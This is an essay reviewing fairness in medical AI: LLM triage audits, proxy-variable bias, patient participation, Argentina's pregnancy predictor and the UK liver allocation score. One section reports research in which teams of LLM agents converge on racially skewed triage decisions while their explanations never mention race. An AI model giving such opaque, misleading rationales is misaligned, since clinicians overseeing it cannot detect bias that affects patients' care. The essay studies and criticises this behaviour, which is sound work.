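| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 2.6% |

The net shift is probably the better measure of bias. A model that answers partly at random will sometimes change its answer even when the patient stays the same, but these random changes should raise the answer for each version of the patient equally often.

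Wang and colleagues then formed teams of five agents from the same model. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer over two rounds after reading answers from others in its team. A final step combined the five answers into one decision. In one arrangement, every agent read all the others' answers. In the rest, the agents were linked in a ring, a chain, or a hub with four spokes. All 20 combinations of model and arrangement gave Black patients more urgent care on average. The gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level, equivalent to moving two to seven Black patients in every 100 up by one level. The Black version received more urgent care in 57 of 60 separate runs, and there was no gap in the other three.

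In one case, a 47-year-old man with a past cardiac arrest had a fever two days after a medical procedure. When the case described him as white, all five agents chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3. The two then switched to match the majority, making the team unanimous at level 2. Discussion had eliminated the only two answers that were the same for both versions, although it can also correct one agent's odd mistake.

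A doctor reading either record would have seen nothing wrong, because both levels were defensible. In a further test, Wang and colleagues had the agents explain themselves, and examined 1,983 explanations from cases in which the team decided differently for the two versions. None mentioned race, so reading them would not have helped the doctor either. The researchers call this "disparity laundering", because it makes a biased decision look like a neutral consensus.

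Attempts to reduce the gap at the last step mostly failed. Adding an instruction to ignore demographics at that step changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, with no consistent improvement. Removing race from the text at that step did no better, because the agents had already seen it and their ratings reflected it. Warning every agent about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

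Giving each of the five agents a different version of the patient (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or no race stated) worked when all the agents could read one another's answers. The gap between the answers for the Black patient and the white patient then shrank by 67% to 94%. In a chain, where each agent read only the answer of the one before it, the gap grew in three of the five models.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound because they measure how closely the agents agree with each other by the end of the discussion, not the gap in care between Black and white patients. A team that sees all five versions gives one answer for the case whatever the patient's race, so the gap in care is zero by design. Withholding the patient's race from all the agents also makes that gap zero, and this simpler fix was about as accurate in the tests. Wang and colleagues argue that their method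 could still help when race is not stated but other details reveal it. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Labels that are not demographic

Those other details may matter more than the demographic label. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) described patients using 32 characteristics, each in a positive and a negative form, and found discriminatory triage through these proxies.

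Philip Jarrett and colleagues checked models' choices against what happened to the patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they used records from emergency departments in California and Massachusetts to pair patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later got much worse. They asked three open-source language models which patient should have priority. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the record and asked again.

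*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports on 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording had this effect more often than neutral wording every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

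The wording result is harder to interpret. One pair compared "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second phrase is harsher, but it also describes a patient in a different and more dangerous condition. If anything, a doctor should worry more about that patient, so a model that lowers their priority makes a medical error as well as repeating a stigma.

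Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This does not contradict the results from the teams of agents, because Jarrett and colleagues counted a shift as harmful if it moved priority away from the patient who deteriorated, and a label that raises a patient's priority would not do that. The finding suggests that an audit limited to race would have missed the most dangerous errors. If staff write "frequent visitor" more often about homeless or Black patients, those errors will affect these groups more.

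*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found no significant effect of race or gender on the advice from OpenAI's health product, although the test could not exclude differences large enough to matter. But the product directed patients to less urgent care than they needed in 52% of the emergencies. This is a much larger problem than any racial gap in the triage audits, and a counterfactual audit would not detect it if it affected every group equally.

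### When is the difference unjust?

The difference in scans is the easiest to judge. A patient's income is not evidence of whether they need a CT scan, and recommending fewer tests to poorer patients favours people who already have more. That is unjust under almost every theory of justice, whether the theory is based on equality, priority for the worse off or total benefit.

The mental health assessments are a little less clear. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, so a utilitarian might accept some extra screening. A relational egalitarian would object that a gay man with a strained back is entitled to have a doctor examine his back, and that treating his sexuality as a symptom is disrespectful even if the assessment does no harm. In this case the utilitarian should probably oppose the assessment too, since it takes time and could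 distract staff from the injury.

The hardest case is when models triage Black patients as more urgent, because human staff have tended to make the opposite error. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of gender bias in triage, cites research in which Black patients got lower urgency ratings and waited longer than matched white patients. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes the models' behaviour as "mirroring" nurses' disparities against Black and Hispanic patients, but models that over-triage these patients do the opposite.

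Wang and colleagues argue that the shift is harmful in either direction because care comes to depend on who patients are rather than what they need, staff have less time for others, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. Their argument is convincing if the Black and white versions of a patient have the same need. The audit assumes they do because the text is the same. But if a nurse underrates a Black patient's pain and writes "mild", that patient is sicker than a white patient with the same note. A model that treats the note as less reassuring for the Black patient could then be correct, much as "no family history" was less reassuring for Black patients in the bowel cancer study.

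If the needs are equal, the shift is an error, probably reflecting a stereotype the model learned from its training text. A luck egalitarian would object that a white patient waits longer because of a trait nobody chose. A prioritarian also has little reason to defend the shift, because the worst-off person in an emergency department is usually the sickest, and race is a poor guide to who is sickest.

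Someone could still defend the shift as compensation. If nurses rate Black patients' cases as less urgent than they are, a model that rates them as more urgent might bring their waiting times into line with everyone else's, which a strict egalitarian would welcome. Affirmative algorithms have the same defence, and it works only if the two errors offset each other for the same patients, because moving a Black patient with a sprained ankle up a level does not help another whose heart attack a nurse has missed.

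Calling this compensation would also be odd, because nobody decided on it. A hospital that wanted to make up for past undertreatment could say so, choose how much to adjust and let patients challenge the policy. The agents did not mention race in their explanations, and most teams also gave Hispanic and Asian patients more urgent care than white patients. That looks more like a general reaction to a minority label than a response to any particular group's history.

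### What outcomes could settle

Comparing the models' ratings with nurses' ratings can't show which explanation is right. In the team study, the models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the nurses had, so rating the Black version of a patient as more urgent brought four of the five models slightly closer to the nurses' ratings. But those ratings are also judgements, and the nurses may have underestimated how urgent Black patients' cases were.

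To judge whether a model should treat Black patients as more urgent, researchers would need to know what happened to Black patients and others whose notes looked alike. Some additional urgency would be justified only if the Black patients more often had a cardiac arrest or died within a day or two, because their notes would then have understated their risk. Admission to intensive care would be a weaker measure, because it depends on doctors' decisions. If 6% of one group and 4% of the other deteriorated, a study would need about 1,900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

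Even then, a hospital would need to check how its staff use the model's advice, since nurses might overrule it more often for some patients. It could switch the model on for randomly chosen shifts and compare waiting times, missed emergencies and needless admissions in each group, including among patients moved down the queue.

Evidence from observed outcomes is still missing. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and found that the results on equity were projections based on assumptions, not observed outcomes. The paper's own modelling suggests that AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Most emergency departments would welcome those totals, but the totals don't show whose illnesses the model would catch or who would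 wait longer because of the false alarms.

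## Who should take part in the decisions, and what does it change?

An emergency department that adopts AI triage has to decide how many extra false alarms to accept for each missed illness it avoids. Developers and managers usually make this decision, though patients live with the result. One reason to involve patients is that they know things developers don't. For example, a woman with heart failure who lives two hours from the hospital could tell developers that emergency admissions are a poor measure of how ill people like her are. The other reason is that people have a claim to a say in decisions that affect them, even if they have no new information to offer.

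These reasons can lead to different arrangements. To learn what patients know, a hospital could interview a dozen well-chosen people and leave the decision to its staff. If patients have a claim to a say, it also matters whom the interviewees represent and whether the staff can ignore them, which WHO's clause on participation leaves open.

### Consultation, co-design and shared control

In a consultation, an organisation asks people for their views and then decides by itself. In co-design, people work with the developers while the model is being developed. Under shared control, people or their representatives have votes or a veto, which they keep once the model is in use.

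A citizens' jury is a thorough form of consultation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* explains that a representative sample of citizens meets for several days, hears expert evidence and reaches reasoned conclusions. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* describes a 2023 Australian jury that considered "under what circumstances, if any" the country's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The words "if any" allowed the jurors to reject the idea, but juries often have less freedom. *Public Preferences in Resource Allocation for Insurance Coverage of Dental Implant Service* reports that the government set the agenda for a South Korean health insurance jury, and that the questions were more about technical details than values.

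Fleisher, Kiser and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop at the University of California, San Francisco, which recommended involving community members in governing, developing and evaluating models, including choosing performance metrics. Its organisers suggested a community advisory board, but this would be co-design at most unless the board could overrule other people's decisions. The workshop also called for a register of the algorithms in use, a modest but necessary step because people can't object to a model if they don't know it exists.

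The table shows which decisions participants can usually influence.

| Decision | Consultation | Co-design | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which problem to work on | Rarely, because the organiser sets the question | Sometimes | Yes |
| What the model predicts | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness metric | Advice only | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold | Advice only | Yes, before launch | Yes, including later changes |
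| Withdrawing the model | Advice only | Rarely, because the work usually ends at launch | Yes |

Letting people help choose the metric or the threshold does little good if the algorithm predicts the wrong target. A patient panel could have chosen the fairness metric for the algorithm that predicted cost, and the algorithm would still have passed over sick people who had received little care.

### The pregnancy predictor in Salta

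Officials in Salta, a largely rural province in northern Argentina, had good reason to worry about teenage pregnancy. In 2017 girls under 19 had 4,914 babies there, more than 18% of all births, according to official figures reported by TNI (2023), a research institute. In March 2018 the province's Ministry of Early Childhood and Microsoft announced a system to predict which girls would become pregnant. The governor said on television that the system could name, five or six years ahead, girls who were "86 per cent predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy.

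*Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) reconstructs how the system worked. Officials collected data on girls and young women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, any disability, the size of the household and whether its bathroom had hot water. They did not seek data on boys or men, and apparently collected nothing on contraception, sex education or sexual violence. El Cronista's *sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre politicas publicas* puts the data set at more than 200,000 residents, including over 12,000 girls and young women in that age range. The ministry's partners included UNICEF, a housing charity and a nutrition charity whose founder opposed contraceptives and sex education in schools. In Hagerty and colleagues' account, the girls have no part in any decision.

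Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires found that the developers had tested the model on data they had also used to train it, which makes a model look more accurate than it is. They also concluded that the data could not show whether a girl would become pregnant in future. The World Wide Web Foundation urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model was supposed to help with the problem, but the ministry did none of this.

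The interviews in *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* (Flores and Ferro, 2026) give some idea of what the girls could have contributed. Flores and Ferro spoke to 12 young mothers in Salta who had become pregnant at 15 or younger. Many were told about contraception too late, and some had been misinformed or did not know how to use it. The United Nations agency that commissioned the study had suspected that sexual abuse lay behind many such pregnancies, but most of the young women, with two exceptions, did not report or recognise any. In rural and Indigenous communities, people saw early motherhood more as destiny than as a choice.

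Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is, and they took place six years after the launch. But they suggest a need for earlier and better sex education, which can be provided without listing girls by name. Until 2018, Salta did not provide the comprehensive sex education that a 2007 national law required. The girls could have raised sex education only if they had been given a say in whether to predict pregnancy at all.

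### Accountability for reasonableness

People with a say will often disagree, and then someone needs a fair way to decide. Accountability for reasonableness, which Daniels developed with the psychiatrist James Sabin, is meant for disagreements over limits to care. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, sets out its four conditions:

- Publicity: anyone can find out what the organisation decided and why.
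- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can justify to one another, would accept as relevant.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Regulation: voluntary or public regulation ensures that the organisation meets the other conditions.

The hospital with 300 nursing places would have to make public that its model predicts emergency admissions and why it chose a threshold of 0.30. The woman with heart failure could then appeal on the grounds that her score reflects her distance from the hospital. But a committee could meet all four conditions without including any patients. Later writers have therefore proposed two more conditions, which Nyrup (2021) describes in *From General Principles to Procedural Values*. Inclusiveness requires input from everyone affected,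 and empowerment requires steps to reduce differences in knowledge and power.

Agreeing on which reasons are relevant also doesn't settle how much each should count. Heinrichs cites Alex Friedman's point that people who accept both need and efficiency as reasons can disagree just as stubbornly about their weights. They may not even agree on which disagreements are reasonable. Gabriele Badano objects that the relevance condition admits cost-effectiveness, which adds up benefits instead of considering each person's interests. He would allow only principles that nobody could reject if everyone were committed to finding principles that others could accept.

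Drawing on research on algorithmic fairness, Heinrichs also objects that fair-minded people can exclude a reason and still get much the same result as if they had used it. US policy on kidney transplants once aimed for the most quality-adjusted life years per organ, which favoured close tissue matches. Most donors were white, so people of colour got fewer transplants, although nobody had treated race as relevant. NarxCare, a US program for detecting misuse of prescription drugs, counted long journeys and multiple prescribers as warning signs. When doctors began consulting it before prescribing painkillers, people who lived far from specialists could lose access to proper care.

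Heinrichs would therefore require decision-makers to measure how a rule affects different groups, and proposes using algorithms to do it. The study of the cost algorithm, for example, measured a disparity that would probably otherwise have gone unnoticed. Other methods estimate how hard it would be for each person to overturn an unfavourable score, which could show whether a right of appeal is less useful to some groups.

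Daniels and Sabin's third condition already requires that organisations be able to revise decisions when new evidence appears, but it does not oblige anyone to look for that evidence. The 2009 kidney equation delayed when Black patients began to accrue waiting time, and this went on for more than a decade before transplant programmes had to find the people affected. The amendment therefore usefully adds to the procedure without refuting it.

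Measurement can't settle the transplant case either. Giving less weight to tissue matching gives people of colour more organs but yields fewer years of life per organ, and fair-minded people can prefer either policy. Someone also has to know which groups to compare, and patients may think of one that staff have missed, such as people who live far away. Heinrichs accepts that measures developed without a group's participation may serve it badly, and that algorithms alone can't fix this.

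### Procedures in place of principles?

Nyrup objects to the principles themselves, because almost everyone can accept "do good" and this hides disagreements that appear once somebody has to make a decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some governments wanted contact-tracing apps to store data centrally, partly to help research, while legal and security experts feared for people's privacy. Both sides could claim to be doing good. Doctors usually handle such conflicts by asking for the patient's consent, but a contact-tracing app works only if enough people use it. And if enough people share their data, a model can often infer private facts about those who refused.

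Nyrup proposes that hospitals and technology companies settle these conflicts case by case, through committees that follow Daniels and Sabin's conditions. People could accept a committee's decision as legitimate without thinking it is right, much as they accept a not-guilty verdict after a fair trial even if they would have convicted. Nyrup would keep the principles because they help identify what is at stake.

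This is sensible, but procedures can hide disagreement too. "Fair-minded" and "relevant" are no more precise than "equity", and Friedman's objection applies to any committee that has to weigh privacy against research. The procedure has the advantage of ending in a decision with published reasons, which people can then challenge. The comparison with a trial also depends on the procedure getting most cases right. Nyrup accepts that a procedure loses legitimacy if it keeps producing abhorrent results. People need some standard of justice from outside the procedure to recognise those results.

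### What people choose when researchers ask them

In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 adults to choose between two kinds of algorithm. One was more accurate overall but misclassified a disadvantaged group more often. The other closed this gap but was less accurate overall. In the health-care cases, people chose the second algorithm 51.9% of the time. Across health care, lending and insurance together, they chose it 65% of the time when it was five percentage points less accurate and 39% of the time when it was twenty points less accurate.

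Democrats chose the algorithm without the gap about 66% of the time and Republicans 33%. At those rates, a panel of 80% Democrats and 20% Republicans would choose it 59% of the time, and a panel with the proportions reversed 40%. Whoever selects the panel can therefore strongly influence its choice. Leaving the choice to experts isn't neutral either. In *From Awareness to Action* (2026), a survey of researchers on fairness in public health, 84% would accept some loss of accuracy for fairness and another 6% a significant loss, though its question was framed differently.

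People also care about why a gap exists. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate models that detect cancer in two races. In one example, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three joint models: one with 88% accuracy for both races, one with 83% for both, and one that kept the 88% and 78%. When they saw differences like these, they tended to judge the model that preserved them as fairer. This preference is hard to defend if taken literally, because 88% for both is better for race B and no worse for race A. Perhaps participants doubted that a model could reach 88% for both. Tong and colleagues recruited largely through university and data-science groups, so patients might answer differently.

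When people choose care for themselves, representative data matter to them, but accuracy matters more. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 US adults chose between imaginary visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI had been trained on data representative of the US population than if they knew nothing about the data. The presence of a clinician raised the likelihood by 18 points, and an AI that was better than a specialist raised it by 33 compared with one that was worse than a general practitioner. People were no less willing to choose an AI trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than one whose data they knew nothing about.

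People have not agreed when asked about the fairness formulas themselves. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), nine of 18 lay participants put a measure of individual fairness first, seven put a measure for subgroups first, and none put demographic parity first. Participants in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) also gave little weight to similar predictions for every race. They preferred measures that compare a model's predictions with surgeons' decisions.

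In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta (2024) explains that researchers use surgeons' decisions in place of patients' outcomes because reliable outcomes take a long time to record. Those decisions may also be biased. Telukunta surveyed 85 members of the public about a model that predicts whether a donated kidney will be accepted. Respondents could express a view on how to measure the model's fairness, but the researchers had already chosen what it predicted.

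### Public judgements in a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that gives a kidney to the most patients, and sometimes several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgements to break these ties.

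They first asked 100 online workers which characteristics of patients ought to count. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 workers then compared eight invented patients in pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. From these 8,092 choices, the researchers estimated a score p for each patient, so that

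P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with past skin cancer scored 0.24, so the formula predicts that people would choose the first over the second about 81% of the time. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with past skin cancer scored 0.003.

In simulations of five years of exchanges, the ordinary algorithm found kidneys for about 62% of patients of every type. The adapted algorithm matched about as many patients in total, but it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring. Almost all of the change was among patients whose own or donor's blood type made them hard to match. Only the order of the scores mattered much, since the results hardly changed when the researchers replaced them with nearly equal scores in the same order.

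This is encouraging for participation because people would need to agree only on a ranking, not on exact weights. But the researchers decided that the number of transplants should come first and kept only the three most popular characteristics. The workers were not patients, donors or surgeons, and Freedman and colleagues advise against using these weights in a real exchange.

A single survey can also misrepresent what people think. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same questions about kidney allocation in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People were almost perfectly consistent in easy cases, but in controversial ones they departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time. The average over a large group might still be steady, but the study did not test this.

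### Control by a community

In all of these surveys, the researchers kept control of the data and the algorithm. Indigenous peoples have pressed especially hard for more control, often after researchers misused their data. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood for what they understood to be diabetes research, but scientists also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In 2010, Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 and return the samples. First Nations in Canada now claim ownership, control, access and possession of data about themselves. Possession helps them enforce the other three claims, because a community that holds its own data can stop a project without persuading a university or going to court.

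Outside health, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand asked Māori speakers to record phrases, collected more than 300 hours of speech in about ten days, and used the recordings to build speech recognition for the Māori language. This community institution chose the problem itself, and it still decides who may use the recordings. Few patient groups have their own engineers, though, and community control does not guarantee that everyone in the community has a say. In Salta, for example, giving control to local leaders would not necessarily have given any to teenage girls.

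### Tokenism, pay and prejudice

A hospital can claim participation after buying a model and then convening a panel to discuss the wording of a leaflet. Salta's ministry could cite UNICEF and two charities as evidence of participation. A simple check is to find out which decisions were still open when the panel first met, and whether the organisation must publicly explain rejecting the panel's advice.

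Participation is also work, and it is often underpaid. Freedman and colleagues paid 85 cents for a survey that took nine minutes on average, or about $5.70 an hour, which is less than the US federal minimum wage. Co-design can take months. If it is unpaid, people with insecure jobs or children to look after will mostly not take part, and they are often the people whose records contain the least data.

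A randomly selected panel can leave out a minority. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of its members. The obvious remedy is to invite more people from the group than its share of the population would suggest, as WHO allows developers to do with data. The panel then no longer mirrors the population, but that is easy to defend if the group has more at stake or knows more about the problem.

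The most serious objection to letting the public decide is that majorities can be unjust. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* summarises a study of more than 40 million choices about whom self-driving cars should spare. People preferred to save those of high social status over those of low status, and those of healthy weight over those who were overweight. It would be wrong for a hospital to build either preference into a model. Salta is one of the most conservative parts of Argentina, so a representative panel of its adults might well have approved the pregnancy predictor.

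Nyrup gives an example of a minority with good reasons for its position. In the 1980s, gay activists initially resisted the reporting of HIV infections by name because a breach of privacy could expose people to much worse discrimination than a breach involving other diseases. Nyrup thinks such reasons need not always prevail, but they might not be considered at all in a simple majority vote.

Freedman and colleagues used a characteristic only if more people thought it should count than thought it should not. This filter is useful, and most participants did not consider race acceptable, but it is still a majority vote. Ruling some options out beforehand, for example through laws against discrimination, is a firmer safeguard. People would still have a say, but within limits they could not vote to remove, which is how most democracies treat basic rights.

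### Evidence of a changed model

Of these studies, only the kidney exchange experiment traced people's judgements through to an algorithm's decisions about patients, and the patients were simulated. The surveys recorded preferences but did not show that any hospital acted on them, and the San Francisco workshop produced recommendations. Te Hiku's software exists because a community institution chose to build it, but nobody can compare it with what a company would have made from the same recordings. None of this work measured whether participation improved anyone's health.

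Researchers could test this more directly by giving two teams the same hospital records and the same 300 nursing places, having only one team work with a patient panel, and comparing what each team's model predicts and whom it selects. Hospitals could also publish every change a panel requested and the result. After launch, a panel needs to know how the model is performing before it can sensibly ask for the model to be withdrawn, but in *From Awareness to Action*, 81% of the researchers reported little or no monitoring of fairness.

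## How should AI share out scarce care?

Even if a patient panel agreed that the nursing scheme's 300 places should go where they matter most, the developers could still be unsure how to rank patients. An algorithm can rank them by risk, need or expected benefit. Risk is the chance that something bad will happen to a patient without the service, need is how badly off the patient is now, and expected benefit is the difference the service would make.

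| Patient | Severity of illness now (0 to 10) | Risk of emergency admission without a nurse | Risk with a nurse | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with advanced lung disease | 7 | 60% | 57% | 3 points |
| Man with diabetes who forgets his insulin | 4 | 35% | 15% | 20 points |
| Housebound woman with severe arthritis | 9 | 12% | 8% | 4 points |

Ranking by risk gives the place to the man with lung disease, ranking by need to the woman with arthritis, and ranking by benefit to the man with diabetes. "Benefit" here means only fewer emergency admissions. If a nurse could greatly ease the woman's pain, and the hospital counted that relief, she might rank first by benefit too.

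Risk is the easiest of the three to learn from ordinary records. To learn the benefit of a nurse, developers would need to know how each patient would have fared with and without one, but the records show only one of these outcomes. A trial that assigns nurses at random can estimate the average benefit, but it may include too few members of a small group to show how much they gain.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) compares two rules for allocating care in a simulation where 500 patients compete for 50 scans and 30 monitored beds. One rule served patients whose risk was above a fixed level until the places ran out. The other served those whose risk would fall most, with more weight on severe illness. The second rule scored 18% to 25% higher, although the risk predictions were equally accurate. A higher score was almost guaranteed, because the score measured much the same thing that the second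 rule was designed to maximise. The more useful finding is that the rule's advantage grew as places became scarcer, since the order in which patients are chosen hardly matters when nearly everyone gets a place.

### WHO's warning about maximising health

WHO warns in the ITU edition of its guidance that an AI system trained to "maximize global health" might allocate most of its resources to keeping healthy people healthy, and little to disadvantaged people. WHO also expects that maximizing net benefit would favour the young and divert money from costly procedures for the old.

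An AI system that only adds up years of life could favour healthy people over very sick ones when prevention competes with treatment. Suppose a sum of money could give 1,000 healthy people an extra five weeks of life each, or 20 very sick people an extra three years each. The system would choose the first option, because it adds about 96 years in total and the second adds 60. This concern applies less well to a queue in which everyone is ill, such as one for liver transplants, because a healthy person gains nothing from a new liver.

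WHO demands that humans ultimately make the life-and-death decisions in systems that ration care, and that the people affected have a right to contest them. Britain's system for sharing out livers shows that both demands are harder to meet than they sound.

### Britain's liver score

On 31 March 2025, 781 people were on the UK's waiting list for a liver, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation. Livers used to go to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients mainly by need. Since March 2018, an algorithm has ranked patients across the country for most livers from brain-dead adult donors. Livers from other deceased donors still go to a centre, which picks the patient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims are to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths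 on the waiting list.

The algorithm calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient whenever a liver becomes available:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into its allocation score. It calls one quantity in the score "utility" and the other "need", though "need" is really a measure of the patient's risk of dying soon without a transplant.

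Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated allocating livers by how long patients would survive without a transplant, by how long they would survive with one, and by the two combined. Giving livers to whoever would die soonest means some go to people too ill to survive for long afterwards, while giving them to whoever would live longest with a transplant means some go to people who could safely have waited. Subtracting expected survival without a transplant from expected survival with one is a sensible way to avoid both mistakes.

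The benefit score is one part of the scheme, and the only part that needs a prediction. The most urgent patients come first, in order of registration. Patients with certain less common conditions, called variant syndromes, are ranked by waiting time. A random draw reserves for them about 10% of the livers that reach the ordinary list, which is roughly their share of new registrations.

### Why younger patients wait longer

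The score turned out to favour older patients. The table gives the median figures for patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

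The two groups were equally ill by the usual measure, but the algorithm predicted that the older patients would die much sooner without a transplant. It also predicted that both groups would live equally long with one, because the score counts only the first five years. A 35-year-old might live for decades with a new liver, but the years after the fifth don't add to the score.

If the younger patient would live 25 years with a transplant and the older one 12, the younger patient would gain about 22.6 years over a lifetime and the older one 11.3, so the order would reverse. WHO expected maximising benefit to favour the young, but in Britain it favoured the old because of the number of years chosen for the calculation. Counting more years would rely on forecasts that nobody could check for decades and would move older patients down the list, so that choice would not be neutral either.

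The predictions may also be wrong. Doctors used to give livers to patients who seemed close to death, so past records often don't show how long such patients would have lived without one. A model has to estimate this, and if it does so badly for younger patients, it may overestimate how long they can wait.

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. A longer wait isn't necessarily unfair. If older patients get worse faster, making waiting times equal would let more of them die on the list, and death rates did even out across ages after the matching score came in. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues make a more serious complaint in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, arguing that some younger patients seem unable to get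 a liver however ill they become. The Edinburgh figures partly support this. Many younger patients needed a severity score above 60 before an offer was likely, while some older patients could expect one with a score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. This difference is hard to defend if need is supposed to affect who gets a liver.

It would be easier to accept if the scheme had clearly saved many lives, but the evidence is mixed. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly. These figures compare different periods, and the later one includes the pandemic, so they can't show what would have happened under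 the old rules.

### Who decides, and who can object

In the liver scheme, a surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or decline each offer, and surgeons decline many of them. The NHS Blood and Transplant review counts 69 patients who were offered 11 or more livers, including one who was offered 34. But a surgeon decides only after the algorithm has offered a patient a liver. If the algorithm always ranks a patient too low to receive an offer, no surgeon decides whether that patient should get any of the livers that the score allocates.

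Patients can't do much with a right to contest in those 45 minutes, so they have to use it earlier, which requires knowing their score. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of patient charities asked for independent experts to review the calculation and for it to be published in a form that helps patients understand it. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a liver disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, an official review of the scheme then drafted recommendations that included an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable.

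When a patient wins an appeal over their place in a queue, others move down without having been heard. Appeals therefore work best against errors in a patient's data or against a rule that affects many people. Complaints about age concern a rule of this kind, and changing it is slow. PSC Support points out that some agreed changes had not been made after more than five years. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still listed age among the 16 facts.

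Mistakes can also enter an allocation scheme unintentionally. In September 2019, when new kidney and pancreas schemes were launched, an unexpected and untested change reached the liver scheme. For eight days it altered how many patients appeared on the lists of named candidates. Patients could hardly have contested the change, because only the people running the system could see it, so routine testing is a better safeguard here than relying on patients to object.

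A much simpler rule can also disadvantage a group. Britain used to offer hearts from donors aged 16 or over to adults before children, and urgently ill children waited up to five times longer than urgent adults. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that from December 2026 children will often come first, which NHS Blood and Transplant expects to increase their heart transplants by a third. Some adults will presumably wait longer. Doctors and families could at least see which rule to challenge, whereas the disadvantage to younger liver patients came from a calculation with 22 inputs.

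### Counting the quality of the years

The liver score counts a year of exhaustion the same as a year of good health, whereas quality-adjusted life years multiply time by a weight from 0, for a state as bad as death, to 1, for full health. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 therefore count as 8.

This would help many people with PSC, who can live for years on the waiting list with a very poor quality of life. Suppose one such patient would survive four of the next five years without a transplant and another only one, and both would survive 4.5 years with one. The transplant gives the first patient half a year and the second 3.5 years, a ratio of seven to one. If life on the list has a weight of 0.5 and life after a transplant 0.85, the gains become 1.8 and 3.3 quality-adjusted years. The second patient still ranks higher, but now gains less than twice as much as the first. For this reason, PSC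 Support wants quality of life to count, though it accepts that validated tools to measure it in these patients are lacking.

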